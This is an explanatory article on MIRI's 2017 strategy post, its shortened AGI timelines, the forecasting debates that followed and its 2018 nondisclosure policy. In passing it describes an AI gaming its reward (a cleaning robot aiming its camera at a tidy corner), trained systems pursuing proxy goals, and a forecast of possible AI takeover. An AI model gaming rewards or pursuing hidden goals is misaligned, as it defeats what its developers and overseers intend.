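# MIRI's "2017 Updates and Strategy" post and its shortened AI timelines

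## MIRI in early 2017 and what the post announced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose mission is to make sure that smarter-than-human AI has a good effect on the world. In April 2017, MIRI told its supporters in a blog post, *2017 Updates and Strategy*, that its senior staff had come to think human-level AI was more likely to arrive soon. It also announced some exploratory research that it would keep private at least until late 2017.

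*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary in how much they require. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a demanding definition that requires a system to be at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *AI timelines* are estimates of when someone will develop AGI. They are best given as probabilities by date, and they depend heavily on what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large expert survey whose median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" but 2116 for "full automation of labor", which also requires employers to deploy the machines. MIRI's post used the term AGI without defining it, which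 leaves some room for argument about what would count.

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. The two can overlap, because someone who understands how a system reaches its goals can better control it and can also better build a stronger one. This overlap is the main reason MIRI wanted to keep some of its safety research private.

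### An institute with two agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and took its present name in 2013. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015. In late 2016 MIRI employed seven technical researchers, so it could change direction if a few people changed their minds.

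In Soares's August 2016 strategy update, MIRI ranked technical progress on its research problems first and a larger team second. The problems came from two agendas.

*Agent foundations*, the older one, dates from 2014, and Soares was its main author. It covers how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust its successors, and is mostly mathematics. A typical problem is how an agent should answer "what if?" questions about its own choices. Textbook decision theory has an agent compare its options by asking what would happen if it took each of them. MIRI (2017) explained in a fundraising post that December that this works for a chess program, which is separate from the board it reasons about, but fails for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose such an agent can read its own code and prove that it will choose A. Then "I choose B" is false, and in ordinary logic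 anything follows from a false statement, so the agent can "prove" that choosing B would bring ruin, or a fortune. Researchers had no agreed theory that gave sensible answers to such questions.

The newer agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS), came out in July 2016. It started from the gloomier assumption that there might be little time before AGI, and that AGI might be no more principled in design than present-day deep learning, in which developers train a large network on data and cannot easily read off what it has learned. Jessica Taylor was the agenda's main author, and half the research team had started on it by the time of *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online question session in October 2016. MIRI (2016) devoted part of a workshop to one of its problems, "generalizable environmental goals". For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera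 shows a clean floor can earn it by cleaning or by pointing the camera at a tidy corner. The problem is to give the robot a goal about the floor itself rather than the picture.

So MIRI was already hedging against short timelines about nine months before it announced any change in its forecast.

### What the post contained

MIRI's blog attributes the post to Rob Bensinger, the institute's research communications manager. Bensinger credited Soares with the ideas in a footnote, so the post is best read as Soares's strategy in Bensinger's words. It was probably published on 30 April. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 10 May, mentions the update, and a footnote in the December fundraising post dates the update's budget forecast to April.

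The post begins with the forecast, which contains almost no numbers. Bensinger wrote that MIRI's researchers had no consensus, but that together they assigned "medium-to-high probability" to AGI still not existing in, for example, 2035. On average, though, they thought AGI before 2035 had a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier, citing public signs of progress such as AlphaGo's success at Go. This is a milder claim than "short timelines" suggests, since the staff may well have still thought that AGI would probably not arrive before 2035.

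The rest of the post covers research, outreach and expansion. MIRI planned to spend much of the year on the new private directions while continuing its agent foundations work in public. One of the newer questions in agent foundations concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the simpler ones. Some of those hypotheses might be agents with their own aims, which predict well in order to gain influence over whoever relies on them. Taylor and two colleagues were looking for methods of induction that avoid this. MIRI also planned a somewhat larger budget and had begun looking for software engineers.

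### From the forecast to the plan

Bensinger drew two consequences from the forecast. First, if AGI comes soon, few important new organisations will have time to enter the field before it arrives, so the existing ones will have more influence and MIRI's relationships with them matter more. Second, research priorities change, because slow-maturing work may not be ready in time and an AGI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems.

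Both changes were already under way. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere, had prompted MIRI to spend less time on the AI community at large and more on researchers it knew at the labs. The forecast sped up both changes, and Bensinger wrote that MIRI was now moving in these directions "more quickly and confidently".

The expectation of few newcomers has held up only in part, since Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, grew into a major developer. Still, a group that cultivated people at the existing labs would already have known some of Anthropic's founders. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* cites a January 2014 blog post in which MIRI published an earlier strategy conversation with Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, and two others.

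The standard defence of changing plans in response to a moderate change in probability comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's paper *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*. Work on a problem usually has diminishing returns, and people will have done less of it if the deadline comes early, so each extra year of work adds more in that case. Cotton-Barratt also cites "nearsightedness": people have a better idea of what will be useful soon than of what will be useful in several decades.

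To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that other people will have put 100 researcher-years into alignment before AGI if it arrives early and 1,000 if it arrives late, and that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total. One more researcher-year is then worth ten times as much in the early case. If *p* is the probability of early AGI, a year of work that helps only in the early case has an expected value of *p*/100, and a year that helps only in the late case has (1 − *p*)/1,000, in the same units. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. Someone whose estimate of *p* rises from 8% to 12% should therefore switch from late-case work to early-case work, even though they still think late AGI is far more likely.

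The same arithmetic fits MIRI less well. A group already at 20% should have been favouring early scenarios by 2.5 to 1, and a move to 30% raises the ratio only to about 4.3 to 1. These numbers give a good reason to work on early scenarios but a much weaker one to change course in 2017, which agrees with Bensinger's remark that MIRI was heading that way anyway.

The defence also fails under some conditions. If the first several hundred researcher-years on alignment yield nothing usable, an extra year in the early case is wasted. MIRI thought the problem might need a "major multi-year investment of research effort", though it added that such an investment might come close to being enough. Training researchers and building a field bring benefits that arrive slowly and compound, so neglecting them does the most harm in the late case, to which MIRI still gave medium-to-high probability. Planning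 for the near future also helps only people who predict it correctly. In June 2017, less than two months after the post, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Research that fitted the systems of early 2017 too closely could have failed to apply to AGI even if AGI did grow out of machine learning.

The second consequence also fits poorly with MIRI's public plans. Most AAMLS work fell under "error tolerance" and "value specification", and Soares expected only "limited" public progress on either in 2017. If MIRI was going to do more work for AGI that resembles machine learning, it would have to do most of that work in private.

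The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was also considering short timelines. In early 2017 it reported that its director, Nick Bostrom, had started a project on what the safety community could do if timelines were short (FHI 2017, under "AI strategy"). Eight years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* drew a more cautious lesson from the same uncertainty, one that does not assume AGI will arrive early. It argued that because AGI before 2030 is plausible, frontier developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if timelines prove short.

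### A short list of people to talk to

MIRI aimed its 2017 outreach at the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind, the safety group Future of Humanity Institute, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had given MIRI $500,000 the year before. It wanted to exchange background models, meaning the views about how AI will develop that underlie each group's choice of research. MIRI already had contacts at the two labs, as its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions that Soares had sat on a technical safety panel with people from DeepMind and OpenAI at a conference at Asilomar, California.

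MIRI and DeepMind were already collaborating on a research project when the post was published. Bensinger did not name the project, and neither did MIRI when it listed the collaboration in its May news, so the result is hard to trace.

Soares also handed staff management and administration to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, and much of the broad communications work to Bensinger. This gave him more time to do research, decide what others should research, and talk to selected people outside MIRI. He continued to set the institute's strategy. The division of labour lasted, and in 2023 Bourgon became chief executive and Soares president.

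### The promised write-ups

As a starting point for these conversations MIRI promised a fuller account of its strategic views, on four topics:

- practical goals and guidelines for AGI projects;
- why alignment is difficult enough to need years of investment;
- why developers need a deep understanding of how an AI system's thinking achieves its objectives;
- "task-directed" AGI, and ways to limit the scope of what an AGI system works on.

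MIRI published this account late and in pieces. In its December fundraising post, it acknowledged that it had not yet written up much of its thinking in detail, and offered an eight-step sketch. The sketch works backwards from the outcome MIRI wanted, with each step giving the most likely way to reach the one before. MIRI thought humanity could settle questions about its long-run future well only in a stable period without severe time pressure. Someone would first have to end the period of acute risk from AGI, which MIRI expected to take a new technology. The most likely source of that technology was a task-directed AGI, which would carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering jobs. Its developers would have to align it and limit its capability to what those jobs required, since extra capability makes alignment harder. They would need a large enough technological lead to spend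 time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how their system solves problems. To have that understanding, researchers would need to steer early towards designs that people can understand, and MIRI placed its own research at this step.

In the middle of the chain, "do this job without undesirable side effects" may be harder to specify than it sounds. Defining "undesirable" could involve much of the same difficulty as specifying "do what is good for humanity". MIRI presented the chain as its mainline scenario and acknowledged other, less likely paths to a good outcome.

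The sketch covered task-directed AGI and the understanding of AI cognition in a few paragraphs total. In November 2017, Yudkowsky published two dialogues on the difficulty of alignment that drew on computer security. The much longer list *AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022.

The guidelines for AGI projects took almost as long. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists six requirements, each with grades: trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an alignment mindset and sufficient resources. On resources, a project at least a year ahead of the general field counts as "improving", while "adequate" requires a two-year lead over everyone. Yudkowsky called for secrecy because he expected at least a year in which developers could not yet use their AGI safely for its task, but anyone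 who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world with it.

Yudkowsky wrote the draft in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He wrote harshly about the labs MIRI was courting, saying that there were "literally zero projects" that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good could join, and that OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind in several respects. That December, MIRI made a milder version of this claim in public, writing that no existing project met all its conditions. MIRI did not publish the full document until 30 May 2022, because its staff had repeatedly tried to revise it and were never happy with the result. They eventually released the old draft with light edits and scattered reminders that it dated from 2017.

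## Why MIRI expected AGI sooner, and how the forecast has fared

MIRI's post was vague about how likely AGI was before 2035, but clear that its researchers' average estimate had risen. MIRI listed four signs supporting the higher estimate and noted in a footnote that the list was "far from exhaustive".

### Money, ambition and profit

The first sign was that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which MIRI expected to attract more top talent. More people and money should bring AGI closer, but how much closer depends on how hard the remaining problem is, which is hard to judge from funding levels. Suppose the effort going into AI doubles every two years. If it suddenly jumps to twice its expected level and then keeps growing at the same rate, AGI arrives only about two years earlier, whether it was 20 or 50 years away.

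Funders also rely on expectations, which can be wrong. In 2019, Jessica Taylor, by then a former MIRI researcher, cited two projects, neither of which reached its goal. Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, spent about $400 million trying to build AI from parallel logic programs. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion after its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years.

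As a prediction about the field's growth, though, this sign held up very well, and other forecasters were slow to expect that growth. A participant in a 2025 forum discussion recalled that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and that of 2030 to cost $100 million. Both figures were far too low. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had forecast billion-dollar runs by 2025 in a report published two years before the superforecasters' predictions.

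The second sign was that AGI had become respectable. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab, FAIR, all named it as their goal, and more researchers seemed willing to think about general intelligence. This removed a social obstacle, since few people will work directly on something that embarrasses their colleagues. But a lab can aim at AGI and still expect it to take decades. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, used to tell the public that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines".

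The third sign was that groups associated with AGI looked more profitable from the outside. MIRI named no groups and gave no figures, and DeepMind did not report an annual profit until 2020. Still, a lab with its own income can survive disappointments that would drive away its backers, and forecasters have since used revenue more formally. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted two new ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They had previously relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but it is unclear what length would amount to full automation.

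All three signs are about how hard people will try to build AGI. They overlap with the fourth, since a famous success such as AlphaGo attracts money, students and respect. Treating the four as independent evidence therefore counts some of it twice.

### The argument from AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go had long been hard for computers because strong play depends heavily on recognising patterns. MIRI said that within a few months, AI went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the best.

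MIRI thought that DeepMind had succeeded at Go without a great discovery, by using existing, fairly general techniques and a lot of computing power, and had run into "surprisingly few obstacles" in scaling them up. Go had looked like a task that might need a new idea, but it turned out not to need one. If the same is true of other things that people do well, then fewer breakthroughs stand between present techniques and AGI than people thought. A conceptual advance would have been weaker evidence of this, because it would have supplied one breakthrough without showing that fewer were needed.

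Yudkowsky discussed the main objection in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. A win at Go may therefore mostly show that Go was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky thought this was true of chess: the 1997 win by IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov mainly showed that a computer can play superb chess with methods that are hard to apply to anything else. AlphaGo seemed different to him because its methods were more general. He also concluded that the human brain's general learning ability was easier to match with training and hardware than he had supposed. But he did not think that AlphaGo's method would scale to AGI, or that anyone knew how long before AGI to expect a program to win at Go.

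LeCun rejected even this much, saying it was wrong to see AlphaGo as significant progress towards general intelligence because such systems are trained for one purpose in situations where data is plentiful. A Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules, and every game has a clear winner, but running a company or a research project doesn't provide that much data or such clear feedback.

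In 2019 Taylor and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, quantified this disagreement. Taylor's draft model gave a 99% probability that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level AI would be over 10,000 times the number of Go games needed to train AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Christiano put the probability at about 50%, with perhaps a 5–10% chance that it would take many fewer lifetimes than that. Taylor reasoned that acting strategically in the world over a month is much harder to learn than playing one game.

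Progress since then has favoured MIRI's side of the argument. Developers have built systems with very broad abilities, largely by training neural networks on more data with more computing power. The evidence is not completely clear-cut, because MIRI's argument was about the techniques of early 2017, and those needed at least one important addition, the transformer, which came after MIRI's post. Much of the systems' knowledge also comes from human writing.

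### What others were saying in 2017

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, helped run a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 44 years, or by around 2060. A randomly chosen group was instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and its answer was 121 years.

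Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the respondents were giving estimates they had no way to make. The order of the questions may explain some of it. The second group first had to estimate when four particular occupations would be automated, and then when one they expected to be automated especially late would be. Someone who has just given a distant date for one job will want to give a later one for "all occupations".

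Even the shorter answer does not contradict MIRI, because someone can give AGI even odds by 2060 and still think it has a fair chance of arriving before 2035. But claiming a fair chance was bold at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, later pointed to an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

Yudkowsky's October essay was mostly about why people would not react to signs like MIRI's. He began with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. A student alone usually reported it, but five of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thought this was because nobody wants to look panicky, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute.

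He also argued that experts are poor judges of when a technology is close. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky conceded that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right. But he argued that a technology two years away and one fifty years away feel the same to the person making the prediction.

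At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months, researchers had raised the best Winograd score from 50–60% to about 70%, still short of the panellist's threshold but uncomfortably close to it.

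One reader compared Yudkowsky's view to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the last roll, so someone can correctly give the same estimate until the end. MIRI's post is consistent with this analogy if its staff had come to think the die had fewer sides. Yudkowsky allowed that growing enthusiasm and funding might justify saying that timelines were getting shorter, but he thought nobody would know how long was left.

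Yudkowsky had also made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that people often cite as Yudkowsky's forecast. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. The bet is about extinction and not directly about AGI, since Caplan would also win if AGI arrived in 2028 and everyone survived.

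The bet is also better for Yudkowsky than even odds, because he has the use of the money for 13 years. At a real return of 5.5%, $100 would double in that time, so he would break even with almost no probability of doom. At a real return of 2%, he would break even with a 35% probability. Caplan saw it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky said his motive was to use Caplan's perfect betting record to help save the world. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn later accepted the same terms with $250 at stake.

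### An argument about secret reasons

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Taylor argued that people who predict AGI soon get more funding and can justify a race against rivals, so estimates will tend to be too short. She described an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but kept many of its reasons secret to avoid helping anyone build it sooner. A colleague called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

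Readers guessed that she meant MIRI. The description partly fits, since MIRI was keeping research private for similar reasons and had said its list of signs was incomplete. But MIRI had also given four reasons in public, and "probably within 20 years" is a stronger claim than it made in 2017. In late 2018 it said only that many of its staff found short timelines "at least plausible". Others were cautious too. One forum user recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously and insisted on confidentiality. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous.

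The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but unconsciously biased reasoning a "scam". He said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the commercial motives in Taylor's essay did not apply to them. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Another commenter argued that this opposite bias existed because AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when the field lost its funding after inflated promises, and long timelines seemed more respectable to many of them.

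Vaniver, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, agreed with the essay that enthusiasm for technology probably explained why 73% of tech executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years. But Vaniver thought it unreasonable to expect open discussion of strategy for a technology that could be used for good or harm, and added that people might sound as if they had very short timelines when they were only prioritizing the urgent scenarios.

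Even honest secrecy can leave outsiders with nothing to check. In another 2019 discussion, a commenter worried that many people now believed in short timelines mainly because respected figures seemed frightened, while those figures advised against sharing the reasons. One reply to Taylor suggested a sensible compromise of publishing a full probability distribution, saying roughly how much of it rested on private technical views, and explaining the rest. MIRI published its general reasons but not a full distribution, and did not say how much the unlisted evidence mattered.

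About six years later Sarah Constantin, who had been sceptical of the excitement about AI, conceded having been "way too bearish" about its practical and economic impact. Constantin wrote that the boosters of 2019 had been right that people underrated this impact, though "AGI" might have been the wrong word for what was coming. This counts against the view that short timelines were mostly hype, but it does not show whether the secret reasons were good.

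### Scoring the 2035 statement

In 2025, during a forum argument about whose AI forecasts had held up best, someone quoted MIRI's sentence about 2035. They noted that MIRI had apparently never published the individual estimates behind its average, and asked whether anyone there could help provide them, since they would give the forecasters a track record.

In March 2016, Yudkowsky made the remark that comes closest to a numerical forecast from MIRI's senior staff in that period. He said that if he had to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. This range partly reflected what was useful to plan for, since he saw little he could do in under 8 years. He has never liked giving dates, and in the 2025 discussions he maintained that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong.

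In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% probability and Christiano 8%. A common way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, then take the base-2 logarithm to get a score in bits. Yudkowsky scored about one bit better than Christiano on this forecast, which means he gave the outcome about twice the probability.

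Suppose that MIRI's average probability for AGI before 2035 was 40% and a rival's was 15%, roughly what Cotra's 2020 report gave for a similar date. If AGI arrives before 2035, MIRI gains log₂(40/15), or about 1.4 bits, relative to the rival. If it does not, MIRI loses log₂(85/60), or about 0.5 bits. But a "medium-to-high probability" of no AGI could mean anything from 50% to 80%, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7 bits.

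MIRI reported that its estimate had risen, so the more relevant comparison is with its own estimate from a year or two earlier. A rise from 30% to 40%, for example, would raise its score by 0.4 bits if AGI came before 2035 and lower it by 0.2 bits if it did not. The post can't be scored exactly, because it gives neither the old estimate nor the new one and leaves AGI undefined. Cotra's 15% is not a forecast of quite the same event, because she was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster.

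### Forecasts in late 2026

Informed forecasts can change quickly, as those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

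The reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, as AI sped up research and potentially created a runaway loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covered revisions by Christiano, who now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expected superintelligence by 2030. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

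METR's report may be as close to a fire alarm as the field has had, but it did not settle the matter. Mowshowitz devoted a section of the same post to the many sceptics. If the AI Futures Project is right, MIRI was right to shorten its timelines in 2017 and probably should have shortened them further. If the sceptics are right and people are still doing some of the work in 2035, whether MIRI's forecast was correct will depend on what MIRI meant by AGI.

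## From temporary privacy in 2017 to nondisclosure by default in 2018

MIRI's private research began as a temporary arrangement. In April 2017 MIRI planned to spend the year on some "very preliminary and exploratory" safety directions, and did not yet know whether the results would also help people build AGI. It planned to keep this work private "at least through late 2017". In the autumn it would review the projects and decide how much effort they deserved and whether to make any of them public.

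MIRI gave two main reasons for keeping research private. Publishing might bring AGI slightly closer, leaving less time for alignment research, and privacy would save researchers from weighing the risks of each new result. In a footnote, MIRI added that writing for outsiders takes time, but conceded that the writing and the resulting papers are often worth that time.

In the same footnote, MIRI proposed a general norm that research groups should weigh the costs and benefits of publishing anything that could hasten AGI and, when unsure, keep it private unless they have strong reasons to share it. MIRI thought this could apply to safety research and small groups too.

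The private work continued, whatever the autumn review concluded. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI promised a "stronger push" to try ideas out in code and warned donors that most experiments fail. It still aimed to share new insights and techniques with leading AI developers.

In November 2018 Soares (2018) announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Several staff members wrote the post, and Soares explained that his byline meant he endorsed it. In a delayed review of 2017, published soon afterwards, MIRI (2018) wrote that it had been "increasingly adopting" a policy of withholding many of its results since early 2017, so the announcement formalized a practice that was nearly two years old.

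### What MIRI disclosed about the research

MIRI kept the technical details private but described the research in outline. The research grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had started a predecessor about three years earlier, before MIRI's forecast changed.

The most ambitious theme was a new foundation for optimisation, as an alternative to *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks. In gradient descent, a computer measures the network's error, works out how the error would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers changed slightly, and shifts every number a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has only one adjustable number, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the slope is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the computer moves *w* to 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and further steps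 bring it close to 3. A large network has billions of such numbers, and gradient descent can find values that work without anyone learning why.

Soares also worried about what goals such a system would end up with. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans use birth control. Similarly, training a system to achieve X may produce one that pursues something else that correlated with X during training. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but produced systems people could understand and direct. It didn't have to be as fast, and Soares said MIRI's algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

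Soares named two other themes. One was to find parts of cognition that could be transparent to people, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The other was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far put into computational environments. Among other questions, MIRI hoped to clarify whether there is a "loophole-free" way to cap the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser.

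MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that every function receives and returns the right type of value. This suited a group that wanted abstract theory to keep its programs coherent. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said his technical work was mostly on the undisclosed research and involved both mathematics and implementation.

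Charlie Steiner commented on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the announcement. Steiner doubted that a different foundation would help much, because a program that recognises cats will be very complicated whatever method produces it. Steiner suggested that researchers might instead split the complexity into reusable pieces, each small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them.

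### Deconfusion

MIRI called the goal of this research *deconfusion*, which Soares defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. Georg Cantor and others later worked out what it means for two infinite collections to have the same size. Adding eight members to an infinite collection leaves its size unchanged, but subtraction has no single answer, because removing infinitely many whole numbers from the full set can leave none, eight or infinitely many. A student can now learn this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

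Soares thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and about "aiming" an AI system at a task. He offered *logical induction*, an earlier MIRI result, as an example of progress. A few years before, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now they could. He cared more about this change than about any theorem in the paper.

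This kind of progress is hard for outsiders to judge. Soares conceded that the case for the new research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Once MIRI began keeping the research private, outsiders could not examine most of those arguments.

### The argument for nondisclosure

Under the new policy, MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares first defended the policy by arguing that most activity motivated by AI safety already went into influencing or enlarging the field, so MIRI could add more by working directly on alignment. Since MIRI would not be trying to persuade anyone, it would lose less by keeping its results private.

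He then argued that it is very hard to predict whether an insight about alignment will also make AI more capable. An insight might turn out to be like interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, and the errors can grow unnoticed. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. If a number is between 3.9 and 4.1, for example, the bounds for its square root are 1.97 and 2.03. This method takes careful thought to work out, and it makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

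But MIRI's insights might be more like probability theory. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, yet it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An insight like that could lead to more capable AI five or ten years later, by a route its discoverers had not foreseen. Since MIRI could not tell which kind of insight it would find, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

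This uncertainty also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Soares reported that he and others flinched away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. If they looked only for ideas that were safe to share with everyone, they would miss the many that were "only *probably* safe". Researchers said that at closed retreats they could think more freely and their brainstorming went further. They knew what the retreats were for, so their self-reports are weak evidence that the research itself went better.

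Finally, Soares thought that outsiders would lose little. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought that MIRI's current work was at best like Faraday's notes, and that MIRI would later be better placed to decide what to release and to whom.

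This last argument is in tension with the fear of advancing AI capabilities. If outsiders can do so little with the results, they seem unlikely to use them to build stronger AI. Soares's answer is that an idea with no use today may still lead to advances in ten years.

### The costs, and what had changed since 2017

Soares listed five costs, and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
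- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Secrecy itself would bring social costs and logistical work.

Soares wrote that MIRI would try hard to offset the first cost and that he was not very worried about the second. He wrote that the other three would "probably be paid in full", but he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall. He said these costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that they had become more bearable now that MIRI cared less about outreach and had more money.

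In 2017, MIRI kept one exploratory programme private and set a date for review. The 2018 policy made nondisclosure the default for most of its research, with no end date. The 2017 norm applied to results that might hasten AGI, but by 2018 Soares regarded many insights near alignment as potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless".

MIRI had also changed its mind about writing. In 2017 it had said that writing papers was often worth the effort, and had promised a fuller account of its strategy. In 2018 Soares wanted researchers to treat exposition as secondary, and said that explaining what MIRI was doing was no longer a priority. This was a loss for research whose stated product was clear thinking, because writing for sceptical readers is one of the best ways to test whether an idea makes sense.

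### How well this fitted MIRI's own forecast

In the 2017 post, MIRI had said that an AGI that came soon would probably resemble current machine learning. Oddly, its most ambitious new project was an alternative to machine learning's central method. In the same period, MIRI cut back its work on AAMLS, its agenda for systems like present-day ones. It said that it still considered the agenda's problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers working on them had also moved to other projects.

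MIRI wrote in December 2017 that it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact without delays of several years. Soares added that even if researchers made today's systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align in practice. On this view, AGI's likely resemblance to machine learning is a problem that working within that approach does not solve. MIRI also did not need its own algorithms to outcompete others. It hoped to resolve enough confusion to pass the understanding on to whoever would need it before they built AGI.

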